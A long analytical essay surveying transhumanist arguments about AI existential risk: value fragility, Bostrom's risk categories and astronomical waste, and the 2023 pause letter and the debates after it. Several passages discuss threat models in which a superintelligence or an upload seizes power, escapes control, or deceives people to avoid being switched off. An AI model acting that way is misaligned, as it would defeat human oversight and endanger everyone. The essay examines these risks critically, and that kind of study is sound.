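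On this account, transhumanists need no special values. They apply ordinary humanism without making an exception for old age or unfamiliar technology. The argument is persuasive about what is good but less useful for choosing between goods. A surgeon with one heart to transplant might give it to a child instead of a centenarian without denying that both lives are worth saving. The essay also leaves out risk. If people should save lives whenever they can, they have a reason to hurry, because others are dying now, but also a reason not to build anything that might kill everyone.

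### Why a good future depends on detailed goals

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail, because people have several values that a good future cannot do without. He imagines a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks the dislike of repetition, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. He also considers a machine that makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he says he doesn't know whether that is possible.

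Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not see such a mistake as one, because by its own standards it would not have made one. Any agent with a goal has some use for trying new things, since it might find a better method, but once it has a good method it will mostly stick to it. The human desire for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution that other minds need not share. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he traced the point to the philosopher David Hume. Given any mind that prefers a galaxy of happy and varied beings to a galaxy of paperclips, one can specify another that prefers the paperclips, because a preference contains information that facts about the world do not supply.

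Some writers still defend something close to Yudkowsky's youthful view. They say that a machine able to reason well about every other subject would also reason well about morality, and would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing. Even if they are right, the machine might not act on what it realised. People often keep up habits they know are wrong, and a machine without human motives might not even feel the guilt that people feel.

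Yudkowsky expected readers to accuse him of prejudice against minds unlike his own. He replied that if things go right, he pictures a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like him and pursue pleasures he cannot imagine, and he has no objection to that. But he pointed out that only some humans like having many different kinds of mind, and a machine that makes paperclips does not share that preference. A strange and wonderful future therefore depends on somebody passing the preference on.

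The post *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while people are trying to define them but reasonably robust afterwards. A machine that pursued a complete set of human values alongside some other goal could still produce a good world. The discussion also includes the point that things nobody is trying to maximise can exist in large quantities, as carbon dioxide does in the modern economy. This is true, but carbon dioxide is a by-product of things people want. Happiness would have to be a by-product of whatever the machine pursued, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

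Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility more carefully as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The extreme optimisation matters, because neighbours with slightly different values live together without disaster when none of them can remake the whole world. Fragility is therefore most alarming if one machine gains that much power. It is also a problem for anyone who hopes to solve this by giving the machine one person's values, since those differ slightly from everybody else's.

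In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Ben Goertzel complained that the institute went far beyond calling advanced AI a potential existential risk, and that he had not found a clear logical argument for its position, so he had to construct one himself. Fragility is only part of such an argument, which must also show that a machine could become powerful enough to impose its goals on everyone and that its builders would probably give it the wrong goals.

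Together, Yudkowsky's essays of 2007 and 2009 support both enhancement and caution about AI. Someone who wants life to keep improving without limit has more to lose from a worthless future than someone who is content with things as they are. Enhancement also differs from building a new mind. A woman who takes a drug to improve her memory already has human values and can stop taking it if she dislikes the result, whereas the designers of an AI have to supply its values. Yudkowsky's endorsement of enhancement has to be qualified, because he thought that disturbing human values "in the wrong dimension" could destroy them, and a drug that abolished boredom might do that. Neither essay specifies how long people should wait for a safe AI while others die.

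### Bostrom's classification of disasters

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts dangers by scope, which may be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which may be endurable or terminal. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He divides them into four kinds:

- In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
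- In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity permanently loses the ability to become posthuman.
- In a "shriek", some people or machines become posthuman but realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Bostrom's list reflects transhumanist values. It classes a peaceful world of healthy humans who could never become anything more as a crunch, and so as an existential disaster. One of his examples is a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently. But he thought crunches much less likely than bangs and said they should not dominate people's thinking.

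Bostrom places badly programmed superintelligence fourth on his list of bangs, which runs roughly from most to least probable. Ahead of it are the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. Like Joy, he thought that humanity could not rely on trial and error with such risks.

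Bostrom noted that delay alone could count as an existential risk if a desirable posthuman world had to include as many as possible of the people now alive. A smooth transition eighty years from now would then be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would be dead unless life extension or cryonics had saved them. He left open whether to define desirability this way.

### Differential technological development

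Bostrom, like More and Kurzweil, doubted that bans would hold. Many independent states could break them, surveillance was limited, and with a self-replicating weapon a single breach might be fatal. But he thought people could influence how quickly different technologies develop and in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean deploying defences before many powers could attack.

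The proposal falls between Bill Joy's position and Max More's. A transhumanist can use it to support rapid progress in most areas and restraint in a few. Unlike Joy's position, it doesn't require anyone to give up a whole field, but it also doesn't leave the order of discoveries to inventors and markets.

As early as 2002, Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, defended going to war if necessary to enforce a temporary restriction on a technology he otherwise wanted. He imagined that a laboratory had perfected a machine for building objects atom by atom, while designs for destructive replicators were already available on the internet. Countries would then need to restrict the machine's use until they had reliable defences, and to monitor one another closely. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should threaten force and, in the extreme case, attack it first.

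He did not apply this reasoning to superintelligence, which he listed among the technologies to promote. His argument resembled the one Yudkowsky had made a few years earlier for racing against nanotechnology. He wrote that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what", but a superintelligence could help with the other dangers, for example by advising on policy and by shortening the time that dangerous replicators exist without adequate defences. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The possible exception was that nanotechnology would help if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer.

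This argument's assumptions can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of killing everyone unless a superintelligence is there to manage it, and that superintelligence has a 10% chance of doing so whenever it arrives. Building superintelligence first gives a total risk of 10%, and building it second gives 28%. But suppose instead that an early superintelligence would have a 40% chance of killing everyone, because nobody had yet learned how to align it, while a later one would still have a 10% chance. Building it first then gives a total risk of 40%, and building it second still gives 28%, so waiting is safer. People who agree on differential technological development can therefore disagree about when to build superintelligence, depending on how much they think waiting would reduce its dangers and on what else might kill them in the meantime.

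### Security as a condition of the transhumanist project

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) sets out what transhumanists want and what they would need to get it. Their core value is the opportunity to explore the posthuman realm, meaning ways of living, thinking and feeling that human bodies and brains cannot reach. Bostrom denied that this involves giving up present values. He drew on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it after becoming perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman values may therefore already be ours, even though we cannot yet appreciate them.

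Bostrom listed three basic conditions for the transhumanist project: global security, technological progress and wide access. He called security "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement", because humanity can't explore anything if it goes extinct or permanently destroys its potential. He also wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", since people could misuse future technology to cause enormous harm.

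Bostrom's reason for requiring security seems to apply equally to technological progress, since nobody could become posthuman without that either. Unlike an interruption to progress, however, extinction cannot be reversed. Bostrom asked only that transhumanists avoid "unacceptable existential risks", so "nonnegotiable" cannot mean that they must accept no risk at all.

The goal of wide access is a reason to move quickly, because about 150,000 people die every day without any chance to become posthuman. Other things being equal, Bostrom wrote, this is an argument "for moving forward as quickly as possible". He also argued that it would be wrong to painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with six billion very similar people, because "human beings are not disposable". For similar reasons, he thought it important to offer posthuman life to people alive today, preferably within their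 lifetimes, and not only to their successors. The essay thus calls for both safety and speed. The phrase "other things being equal" suggests that safety comes first, but it does not specify how many deaths are worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

### The cost of delay and the priority of safety

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made that comparison for utilitarians, who hold that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. He began with an apparent case for speed. Stars are burning to no purpose, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support worthwhile lives. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars, and that machinery around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so 10³⁸ simulated people could live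 at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer can simulate a person, he calculated the loss more cautiously, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, and still found that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost every second.

On these numbers, bringing the colonisation of space forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom argued that ensuring humanity colonises space at all matters more than doing it sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the delays that people could realistically cause or prevent, which last for years or decades, would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

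He did not show his working, but the figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose the future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Raising the chance of reaching it from 99% to 100% adds about a hundredth of its value, or 10 million years' worth. If the future is longer or survival is less likely to begin with, the acceptable delay is longer.

The enormous numbers of lives cancel out in this comparison, so the result depends on the length of the delay relative to the length of the future. The argument therefore doesn't depend on colonising space, although some critics have attacked it on that point. A civilisation that stayed on Earth and expected to last a hundred million years should accept a delay of about a million years for the same reduction in risk. The argument is much more sensitive to how heavily people discount the future. Bostrom said that some discounting of future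 goods would not change his conclusion, but at a constant rate of 1% a year, raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% would be worth a delay of only about one year.

Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He used the phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from expanding into space late, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, later writers usually use it to mean the loss from failing to expand at all.

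By this argument, a utilitarian should accept almost any realistic delay that makes survival more likely, but it doesn't settle whether a particular delay would do so. A pause that left the danger unchanged would lose a little of the future for no benefit, and it could raise the total risk by keeping people exposed to other dangers for longer.

### What Bostrom conceded to people now alive

The figure of 10 million years depends on the impersonal view, which is that it is good to bring about valuable lives, including those of people who do not yet exist. Non-utilitarians can hold this view too. Bostrom extended his argument to people who value friendship, noble character or art, provided that they count future people and don't give a life less weight because many others exist or because it comes later. On the person-affecting view, outcomes are judged by how they affect particular people,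 and someone who never exists has not lost anything.

The last part of Bostrom's paper is about utilitarians who hold the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see space colonised, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. He placed this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so existential risk would be very important but would not dominate everything else. But a breakthrough against ageing might allow some people alive today to live for perhaps billions of years, and Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. Such people have an enormous stake both in avoiding extinction and in fast progress, because those who die of old age before the technology arrives will lose all those extra years. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore balance deaths from old age against the risk of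 a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Bostrom did not say where the balance lies. If the calculation applied earlier to More's fifth clause uses his figures of six billion people and 55 million deaths a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of about 13 months. The difference between 13 months and 10 million years comes almost entirely from whether future people count. Two transhumanists who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about a ten-year delay.

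In the paper's abstract, Bostrom writes that person-affecting utilitarians should accept "a modified version" of the conclusion, which understates how much he conceded. His own account of transhumanist values leans partly towards the person-affecting view, since it includes concern for people who will die before they can become posthuman. He returned to the person-affecting side of the argument in 2026.

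### Fuller's appeal to catastrophe as opportunity

In a 2015 essay for the IEET, Steve Fuller called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. He argued that Bostrom was thinking in precautionary terms, when a transhumanist ought to think in proactionary ones and ask what a superintelligence's radical changes would make possible.

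Fuller's model was Herman Kahn, the chief analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, during the Cold War. Kahn suggested that a nuclear war might make people more tolerant of human biological diversity, because radiation would cause so many mutations. Fuller credits this kind of thinking with promoting racially mixed marriages, buildings that disabled people can use and the thrift of the ecology movement. He also says the internet arose partly because the US Defense Department wanted scientists to be able to communicate after an attack. He recommends that people imagine some catastrophes have already happened and redesign the world so that life could carry on after them. He compares this to a vaccine, which turns a danger into a benefit, and borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's term "antifragility" for the ability to gain from shocks.

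Most of these examples support precaution. The nuclear war never happened, as Fuller says, and the benefits came from people who prepared for it and lived. Bostrom also recommended preparation, including civil defence, disease monitoring and defences against nanotechnology. The comparison with a vaccine fails for extinction, because a vaccine exposes a patient to something mild enough to survive, and extinction has no mild form. Antifragility also requires somebody to survive the shock and learn from it. Fuller invoked More's proactionary principle, but even that gives priority to avoiding irreversible harm, so he was more willing to take risks than the principle recommends.

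Fuller answers that a disaster would probably kill a large part of humanity but not everyone. This may well be true of climate change or nuclear war. But Bostrom's argument requires only a real chance of extinction, and he thought even a 1% chance would deserve very serious attention. A superintelligence whose goal required all the matter on Earth would also have no reason to stop after killing half the population.

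A catastrophe can be an opportunity only for those who survive it. Fuller says that success depends on whether people, perhaps in the next generation, come to see the changes as good, and he grants that those who did not live through the transition might disagree. Bostrom's objection to replacing the world's population also applies here. Other critics have accused Bostrom himself of caring too little about survivable disasters. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that his definition of existential risk is so strict that it gives lower priority to events that would cause suffering on a planetary scale. He did describe the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, though he added that this does not make endurable disasters acceptable. The complaint applies more strongly to Fuller, who looks for advantages in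 such disasters.

Fuller has a better point when he asks why Bostrom's scenario contains no cyborgs. If people merge with machines as the machines improve, there may never be a separate superintelligence to fear. More had put a similar idea to Joy in 2000, and both Fuller and More needed to show that people could keep up with the machines. But Fuller is wrong to say that Bostrom "refuses to consider" that a human mind might exist outside the body of *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom discussed the advantages of uploading in *Transhumanist Values*, and in *Existential Risks* he considered what might happen if an upload became superintelligent before anyone else did. It might seize power and prevent others from uploading, leaving them unable to merge with machines.

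## The dispute over pausing AI in 2023

Before 2023, transhumanists who disagreed about superintelligence were mostly arguing about machines that nobody knew how to build. In March of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to write and answer questions). The same month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gave transhumanists a specific proposal to support or oppose. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months.

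### What the open letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. More than 31,000 people eventually signed its letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them.

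The signatories also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, public money for safety research and legal liability for harm that AI causes. Their proposed pause did not cover most of the field. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not calling for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

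The new rules were supposed to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as legal precedent, but these require only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". Cars meet this weaker standard but not the stronger one. Developers held to the stronger standard might have to pause for much longer than six months.

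The letter was awkward for transhumanists because many of them shared the signatories' fear of existential risk but rejected their rule for developing AI. The Transhumanist Declaration lists reducing existential risks first among its urgent priorities, and the signatories looked forward to a flourishing future with AI, so a transhumanist could sign without giving up hope of AI's benefits. But the signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". This rule places the burden of proof on innovators, which is the reverse of Max More's proactionary principle.

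The letter also lists human cloning and germline modification (changing genes that a person's descendants will inherit) among the technologies that society has already paused. The Declaration favours wide personal choice over reproductive technologies, so its supporters might regard the restrictions on germline modification as a mistake to correct. The signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They plainly expected people to say no, but someone who hopes that humans will become posthuman might want to know more about those minds before answering.

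Yudkowsky demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs instead of a six-month pause, according to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### More's conditions for disaster and his preference for liability

Max More took a different approach in his essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* (2023). He wanted people to give more weight to how good a future with superintelligent AI could be, and he doubted the worst outcome was likely because it would require so many things to be true at once.

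More took his list of conditions from Rohit Krishnan, who had proposed them in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*. Krishnan borrowed his method from the astrophysicist Frank Drake. In 1961 Drake estimated the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of fractions, such as the share of stars with planets and the share of those planets that can support life. Krishnan multiplied probabilities in the same way to estimate the chance of a dangerous AI. More's essay, as David Wood reports it, has eight of them. The AI must:

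- have real intelligence;
- be agentic, which means having goals of its own and acting on them;
- be able to act in the world, which takes an accurate picture of how the world works;
- be uncontrollable;
- be unique, so that no rival AIs hold it in check;
- have an alien morality, so that it does not act in the interests of humans;
- be able to improve itself, and so escape the limits on what any human villain can do;
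- be deceptive, because otherwise people would see what it intended and switch it off.

The ninth condition in Krishnan's formula is that the AI develops fast. A dangerous system that improved slowly would give people time to test and correct it. Krishnan considers himself a techno-optimist about AI, and he started the exercise thinking AI safety concerns seemed silly. Listing the conditions made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people with those concerns, although his own risk estimate was still lower than most.

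More still wanted the law to hold the makers and users of AI responsible, through existing liability rules, product recalls, property and contract law, and insurance. He mainly wanted to avoid a central "Department of AI", which he thought was most people's first idea and would almost always produce harmful regulation.

The signatories of the open letter had also asked for liability, and their side has since pressed for a stricter form than More did. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, proposes strict liability for developers of the most powerful models, so they would pay for a catastrophe even if they had been careful. According to the accompanying summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026), the new rule would add to existing law on negligence and defective products. Europe is also moving toward the tools More prefers. Axios' *Making companies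 liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a European Union directive due in December will make it easier for people to claim compensation for defective AI software.

An article on the legal site Lawfare defends product liability because it can encourage safer design from the outset. But liability has the same weakness here as in More's earlier appeal to common law, because a company cannot pay for more damage than its assets cover. If a company with assets of $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $1 billion. Insurance helps, since an insurer may insist on inspecting a system before covering it, but Tsalidis argues that a single failure of the most powerful models could do more damage than any insurer could absorb. Someone who takes that danger seriously needs a measure that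 takes effect before the system is built.

### Wood's objections and More's reply

Wood shares More's hopes for AI and expects it to bring "sustainable superabundance" if people act wisely. In June 2023 he objected that More had offered only two choices, stopping advanced AI out of fear or hurrying to get its benefits, and had left out responsible development. Wood compared AI to a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. Instead of turning back or plunging in, travellers can survey the bank, find a narrower place to cross and build a bridge.

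More replied three days later, in a comment under Wood's post, that he had never recommended taking the benefits as fast as possible without safety measures. The last part of his essay listed measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He added that if he had been thinking the way Wood described, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability, and he had done the opposite. This fairly answers the charge that he saw only two options. They still disagreed about who should decide how much caution is enough. More relied mainly on courts, insurers and contracts, while Wood also wanted regulators to set limits in advance where a failure could be global.

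Wood wanted such limits because he distinguished harm from ruin. More had complained that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error and so prevents learning. Wood agreed that when failures are local, it can be right to let them happen and "grow wiser as a result", but he thought people need a different approach when a failure could be global. Under this approach, an inventor could experiment with a delivery robot but not with a machine that might kill everyone.

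The distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply to systems with many uses. A chatbot that gives one patient bad medical advice does local harm. If the same chatbot can help somebody design a pandemic virus, the harm could be global, and its developer may not discover this ability until after training. The open letter treated every system more powerful than GPT-4 as potentially ruinous. That rule is simple to state, but it would also have stopped the training of systems that turned out to be harmless.

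More replied that although it is easy to say regulation could be sensible, regulators have their own incentives, and the companies they supervise often capture them. He gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of a harmful regulator. He also recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how interest groups use government for their own gain.

This is a good reason to design a regulator carefully, but it does not reduce the risk. The nuclear example is also less helpful than it looks. Even a very bad reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed, so regulators who block nearly all new reactors may be giving up too much for safety. The same strictness might be reasonable where an accident could cause human extinction. And if AI companies captured their regulator, it would probably be too lenient with them, which should be a bigger concern for Wood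 than for More.

### Multiplying conditions and adding routes to disaster

Wood also objected to More's arithmetic. He argued that multiplying the probabilities of many conditions produces a reassuringly small number, even though AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. A system might have a design flaw, be badly configured or hacked, meet a situation its makers never anticipated, or interact with other AIs in unforeseen ways. Wood said people should add the probabilities of these failures instead.

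If each of More's eight conditions has a 70% chance of holding, regardless of which others hold, the chance that all eight hold is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of all eight is about 43%. When people disagree modestly about each condition, their estimates of the danger can therefore differ by a factor of seven.

Suppose four independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which leaves about a 19% chance of disaster. Adding the four figures gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts futures with multiple failures more than once.

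Each method suits a different question. More's eight conditions describe one particular disaster, in which a single machine turns against humanity. Most of Wood's failures could happen without one or more of those conditions. A hacked system does not need an alien morality, since the hacker supplies the bad intentions, and a badly configured one can do damage without deceiving anybody. AIs that cause trouble by interacting are not unique. A full estimate would multiply the probabilities of the conditions along each route to disaster and then combine the results. Wood's account also needs some multiplication, because he expects a catastrophe to come from two or more factors going wrong together.

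More accepted much of this. He wrote that Wood's objection had prompted him "to more reflection" and that he had already been uneasy about multiplying. He had explained the method in his essay but avoided using it, presenting his own list of obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought multiplying was mostly appropriate for the specific story of AI doom, but agreed that adding "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks.

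Both calculations also assume that the conditions are independent. Krishnan defended this assumption by pointing out that an AI could be deceptive without being uncontrollable, or improve itself without doing so quickly. This shows only that one condition can hold without another. Height and weight are correlated even though some tall people are light. A more intelligent AI will probably be better at acting in the world, deceiving people and escaping their control, so these conditions are likely to hold or fail together.

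Dependence between the conditions can greatly change the chance that all eight hold. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI research succeeds and gives each condition a 95% chance of holding, and a 30% chance that it stalls and leaves each with about a 12% chance. Each condition still has about a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is about 46%, compared with 6% if they were independent. Conditions can also work against each other, for instance if signs of an alien morality led people to control a system much more tightly. With eight conditions at 70% each, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from zero to 70%.

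Wood's total goes down if his routes to disaster share a cause. Suppose that companies race recklessly in 20% of possible futures, that each of the four failures independently has a 25% chance in those futures, and that none can happen otherwise. Each failure still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is about 14%, compared with 19% if the failures were unrelated. If all four always occurred together, it would be only 5%. Neither a long list of conditions for disaster nor a long list of possible failures shows how likely disaster is without an explanation of how the items are related.

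Krishnan recognised part of the problem. He wrote that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", a lesson he took from finance, so he limited his formula to AI that is smart enough to be dangerous but not unimaginably powerful. That makes it a poor guide to superintelligence, which is close to the extreme he excluded. He also rightly expected people to adjust each figure with the others in mind. For example, they would need to estimate how likely an AI is to be uncontrollable given that it is already intelligent, agentic and deceptive. That probability will usually be higher than the figure for AI in general.

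Developers are also trying to bring about four of the conditions. When ChatGPT was new, Krishnan described it as entirely reactive, but companies want systems that are intelligent, pursue goals, act in the world and help to improve AI. If they succeed, those four will be met, and the other four, at 70% each, have a combined probability of about 24%. That figure depends mostly on whether people can control the systems and give them acceptable values, which is what safety researchers work on.

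### Whether a supporter of technology can make an exception for AI

Many people who wanted a pause said they favoured technology in general. Their opponents often replied that people have feared every new technology and usually been wrong. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, compared the open letter with earlier predictions of doom, such as a forecast by the head of the Smithsonian Institution that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000. It concluded that fears about AI deserve some scepticism.

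Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, rejected this kind of reasoning in *The "technology" bucket error* (2023), arguing that "technology" is too broad a class to forecast from. A bucket error means treating several different things as if they were one. Anna Salamon, who coined the term, gave the example of a girl who thinks she cannot be a writer because she has misspelled a word. Elmore pointed out that ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors are all technologies, but have little in common that would help anyone predict whether the next one will be good.

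She also thought that enthusiasts choose their examples selectively. They celebrate medicines and machines but treat nuclear and chemical weapons separately, although governments have restricted these weapons without holding the world back. She wrote that one could just as accurately call AI a weapon or an alien mind, and that each label suggests a different forecast. She therefore wanted people to ask directly what a more intelligent entity could do to humanity and how to prevent it.

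Elmore replied to the remark that the world has never ended before by saying that it has ended for most species. She added that if humanity had been destroyed, nobody would be here to count it. This is also a strong objection to the list of failed predictions, because any warning of human extinction that people can look back on must have been false so far.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, agreed in the comments that nobody should assume every technology is good, but he defended presuming that a new technology is good unless sufficient evidence shows otherwise. He compared this to the rule that lying is bad. Some lies are justified, but the rule is still worth following because it helps people remember to demand strong evidence before making an exception. He suspected that most people are too pessimistic about new inventions and that this affects how they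 judge AI. He had not seen a good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe.

Someone who knows nothing else about an invention can reasonably presume in its favour, but the historical record justifies only limited confidence. If people had introduced 1,000 major technologies and none had caused human extinction, a standard statistical rule would let us say with 95% confidence that the chance of extinction per technology is below about 0.3%. A 0.3% chance would still mean an expected loss of 24 million lives among eight billion people. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence is a typical technology and that we would be here to record a failure, and both assumptions are doubtful.

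Another commenter, Julian Hazell, pointed out that someone could expect AI to be wonderful with 90% probability and still find a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high, especially since it would be hard to change course. Barnett replied that he too thought the existential risk much too high, and that he supported safety research and careful regulation. He denied only that AI is an exception to the rule that technology is good, by which he meant that the most probable outcome is good. Hazell was asking whether the risk is acceptable. Their answers are compatible, because the most likely outcome of AI could be very good while the risk of catastrophe is still too high to accept.

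A supporter of technology can consistently favour a pause on AI by basing it on a general rule, such as restricting any technology whose first serious failure might leave nobody to correct it. This rule would also cover self-replicating weapons, so it does not single out AI. Another commenter on Elmore's essay observed that supporting all technology except AI fits no standard ideology and is "fairly idiosyncratic". That makes it harder to build a movement around the position, but it isn't evidence that the position is false.

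Anyone who invokes such a rule still has to show that AI probably falls under it. In a talk broadcast by Berkeley Talks (2026), Elmore said that AI could cripple civilisation or cause extinction, and that "the possibility of this alone is reason enough" to seek a pause. This goes too far, since almost anything is possible, and it is hard to reconcile with her earlier advice to examine the details. But examining the details doesn't guarantee agreement, since More and Wood both did so and at first could not agree whether to multiply or add.

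### The objection that stopping AI would stop technology

Opponents of a pause have since argued that the exception for AI will become harder to defend. If AI can replace human labour, including that of researchers, simple growth models predict that economies will grow ten times as fast or more. AI would then produce nearly all new inventions and improvements in living standards, so stopping AI would amount to stopping technology. On this view, pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880, when it was a single technology that most others would come to depend on.

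This objection is weakest against a short pause, which delays growth without ending it. If AI raises annual growth from 3% to 4%, and a six-month pause removes all of the extra growth, output afterwards is about 0.5% lower than it would have been. If AI would have raised growth to 30%, output is about 11% lower, a loss comparable to a deep recession, but growth then resumes and each later invention arrives about six months late. The pause proposed in 2023 would have reduced output by less than these estimates, because companies could have kept using and improving their existing systems.

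The history of earlier technologies also suggests that an early pause would delay few economic benefits. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. Full benefits also required businesses to reorganise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's largest economic effects will likewise take decades. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that advanced AI will spread much faster.

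If AI spreads slowly, it will not drive most growth for a long time, so we would lose little by pausing in the near future. We would lose much more if it spreads quickly, but there would also be more to fear. An AI that could replace most researchers could work on improving AI itself, which is one of the conditions on More's list. The growth objection therefore depends on abilities that also strengthen the case for caution, and a person who accepts the growth forecast can't consistently treat the systems behind it as ordinary software.

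Besides slowing growth, even a short delay may lead to preventable deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for going faster largely because he expects AI to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. The same argument would apply to any life-saving technology, whether or not the rest of the economy depended on it. In 2023, Barnett had written that he was not an effective accelerationist.

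The growth objection is much stronger against a permanent ban on advanced AI. If the growth models are right, people would lose most of the wealth and discovery they could otherwise have had, and perhaps their chance of becoming posthuman. Bostrom shares this concern. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an essay about an interview with him, reports his view that it would be tragic never to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

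But even a permanent ban on AI would not stop technological progress entirely. People developed electricity, vaccines and computers without advanced AI. If AI would have raised annual economic growth from 3% to 30%, a ban would return growth to 3%, and the economy would still double about every 23 years and be 19 times as large after a century. A ban would do more damage if it came after companies had closed the laboratories staffed by people and nobody remembered how to do the work, which is a reason to decide early whether to impose one.

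Few of the proposals are for a permanent ban in this sense. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* defines an indefinite pause as one with no fixed or predictable end, which need not last forever. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The growth objection applies to such a prohibition only insofar as its conditions cannot be met. Supporters of technology could reasonably ask who would declare that scientists had reached a consensus, and what research would help them reach it.

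A limit on superintelligence alone would still allow much of the predicted growth, because the models assume only AI that can do human work. Some economists and forecasters have studied the effects of AI that can do even less. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a critical response to one such estimate, describes how Barnett calculated the effect on output if AI automated only the roughly 34% of tasks that people can do remotely.

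A limit on superintelligence alone would be hard to define and enforce. Millions of copies of a human-level AI, working together at high speed, might be able to do what a superintelligence could, so limiting individual systems might not be enough. Governments could instead restrict the supply of advanced chips, but robot developers also need those chips for training and for simulating the physical world. Restricting them would therefore slow much of the progress that the limit was meant to allow, making the growth objection somewhat stronger again. Supporters of technology who want to stop only superintelligence have good reason to prefer rules about particular training runs and abilities, provided that inspectors can tell when developers break them.

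## Techno-optimists against and for AI safety, 2022 to 2026

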